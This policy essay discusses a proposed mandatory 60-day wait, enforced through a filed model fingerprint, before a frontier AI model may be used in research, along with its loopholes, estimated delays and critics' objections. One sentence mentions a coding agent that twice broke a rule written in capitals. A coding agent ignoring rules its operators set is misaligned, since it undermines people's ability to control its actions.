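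The rules for approving drugs only partly suit AI, because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general model for thousands of tasks and can connect it to new tools after its release. Libnanews suggests that an approval should therefore state which uses and conditions the testers examined. A model approved for answering questions would need another review before it could operate a bank's computers.

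Stopping only public release could also miss much of the danger. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding models back from the public unless developers also delay further development and internal use. It mentions that the US government used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable. A government can therefore already delay a release without a law requiring a test, but such a delay gives the developer no pass mark to meet and the public no test result to read.

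Congress has shown little interest in passing such a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported little enthusiasm for the idea outside Anthropic. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democratic leaders to try to pass one, though the White House may resist.

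### A 60-day wait, step by step

Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as wanting an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend considerably. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and voluntary. A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong the same month would start a fixed wait when a developer files its model's fingerprint with an auditor.

A fingerprint here is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file holding the model's weights. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight will almost certainly give a different one. The string doesn't reveal the weights, so the company can hand it over without giving away its model. Combining the two ideas, a 60-day wait might work like this:

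1. A company finishes training a model, here called B, calculates its fingerprint and files it with the auditor on 1 March.
2. The auditor records the date. The wait will end on 30 April.
3. Until then, the company's researchers can use its previous model, A, to develop future models. They can use B only for testing and for safety work.
4. Evaluators test B and send their results to the agency, which can extend the wait if they find something dangerous.
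5. On 30 April the auditor checks that the model going into the research systems has the fingerprint filed on 1 March. If it matches, the researchers can start using B.

The fingerprint proves that this exact model existed on 1 March, but not that nobody used it in March and April, because copying or running the file leaves the fingerprint unchanged. To check that, the auditor needs records of which model ran on which computers, and a way to confirm that the records are complete. A technical lock would be better than a written rule. Tech Trenches makes this point from experience with a coding agent that twice broke a rule written in capitals. The company's systems could block any research job that tried to use B before 30 April, and the auditor could hold one of the keys.

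A developer might also try to start the clock early by filing an unfinished version in January and training it for another two months. The fingerprint prevents this, since the finished model won't match it. But a small repair on day 50 would also restart the 60 days. Companies would reasonably ask for an exception for minor changes, and would then have a reason to describe large changes as minor. The auditor could allow a repair without a new wait if evaluators repeated the most important tests on the repaired model.

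A company could also exploit the words "much more capable" to avoid the wait. Suppose the wait applies only to a model that scores at least 10% better than its predecessor. A company could release five new models to its researchers, each 9% better than the last, and end up with one 54% better than its current model without ever having to wait. A test can be gradually weakened in the same way if each plan is compared only with the previous one. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

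The company might also never declare training finished. An early checkpoint of B could be useful to researchers before anyone files a fingerprint. The rule should therefore apply to the first research use of any version, whatever the company calls it.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. In March, B could write thousands of worked solutions for a project on making models follow instructions. If the company trained A's next version on them, B would have helped improve that model without appearing in any capability project. An auditor would have to track what B produced and who used it.

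If the law required only a 60-day wait, a company could comply by locking B away and learning nothing about it. The law should also list required tests and make the results due before the wait ends.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long a mandatory waiting period would delay AI that far surpasses human abilities. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly less capable.

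As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delay to research depends on how much the new model would speed it up. A 60-day wait delays research by 10 days if the new model would make the work 20% faster, and by 30 days if it would double the speed. The delay per model can never exceed 60 days, however good the new model is, so a longer delay would require repeated waits for successive models.

Amodei argued that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days if the effect grew in proportion to the wait. Their two results suggest that each added day of waiting gains slightly less time, so the wait would have to be longer. These estimates depend on a forecast of events that have never happened. They also leave out what evaluators learn during the wait, which may matter more than the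 days gained if it leads a company to repair or abandon a dangerous model.

Some critics want a much stronger law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

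### Cost, incumbents, foreign rivals and immature tests

Compulsory tests cost money and delay products that people would benefit from. The Associated Press reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a fixed wait could hold back more progress now than it would have then. Faster improvement is also a reason for the wait, because evaluators have to keep up with it. The proposed wait is less of a burden than it may sound, since it restricts the use of a model in research and does not itself stop the company selling it. Applying the rule to every developer also removes much of the disadvantage that a company suffers when it waits alone. Customers would still lose out if tests held up a release, so the agency should have to publish how long its reviews take.

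The complaint about incumbents comes partly from smaller companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposal exempts companies far from the frontier, which protects most start-ups but not one that is about to catch up. A testing bill of $10 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Having each company pay into a common testing fund in proportion to its revenue would remove most of this disadvantage.

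Le Pogam also objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, because nobody would check the officials who hold the power to block. The criticism is fair, since the outline does not yet describe any appeal. Congress could require the agency to give written reasons and let companies challenge them in court. States could also act if the agency became too lenient, because Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that they may exceed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that he would keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with federal law.

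President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If every 60-day wait delayed American developers by a full 60 days and China never slowed down, three to six waits would use up the lead. The actual delay from each wait should be shorter, but repeated waits would still add up. Amodei therefore wants to slow China as well. He told Congress that it could have "the best of both worlds" by combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft.

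That reply depends on controls that may leak. A wait would be easier to defend if its length depended on the measured lead, or if China accepted a similar wait, which is the appeal of Hinton's international authority. The objection about foreign rivals applies much less to rules on who can sell a model in a given market. The EU's testing duty, for example, covers both Chinese and American developers that sell there.

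The remaining objection is that nobody knows how to test these models well enough to write the tests into law. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky warned that premature regulation could be badly designed and impede progress, while research on the risks might take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, and that policymakers encourage this. Two years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built". It found that the proposal specified the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models.

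A law can set the duty to test, the time allowed, the tester's access and the publication of results without prescribing the test method. The EU does part of this by requiring tests to reflect the state of the art, a standard that should become more demanding as methods improve. Poor tests are a much stronger argument against a permanent numerical pass mark than against compulsory testing. They also weaken the case for automatically banning any model that fails, because a bad test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Until the tests improve, an agency would do better to respond to a failed test by extending the wait and requiring more tests, and to block a model outright only when evaluators can demonstrate a danger.
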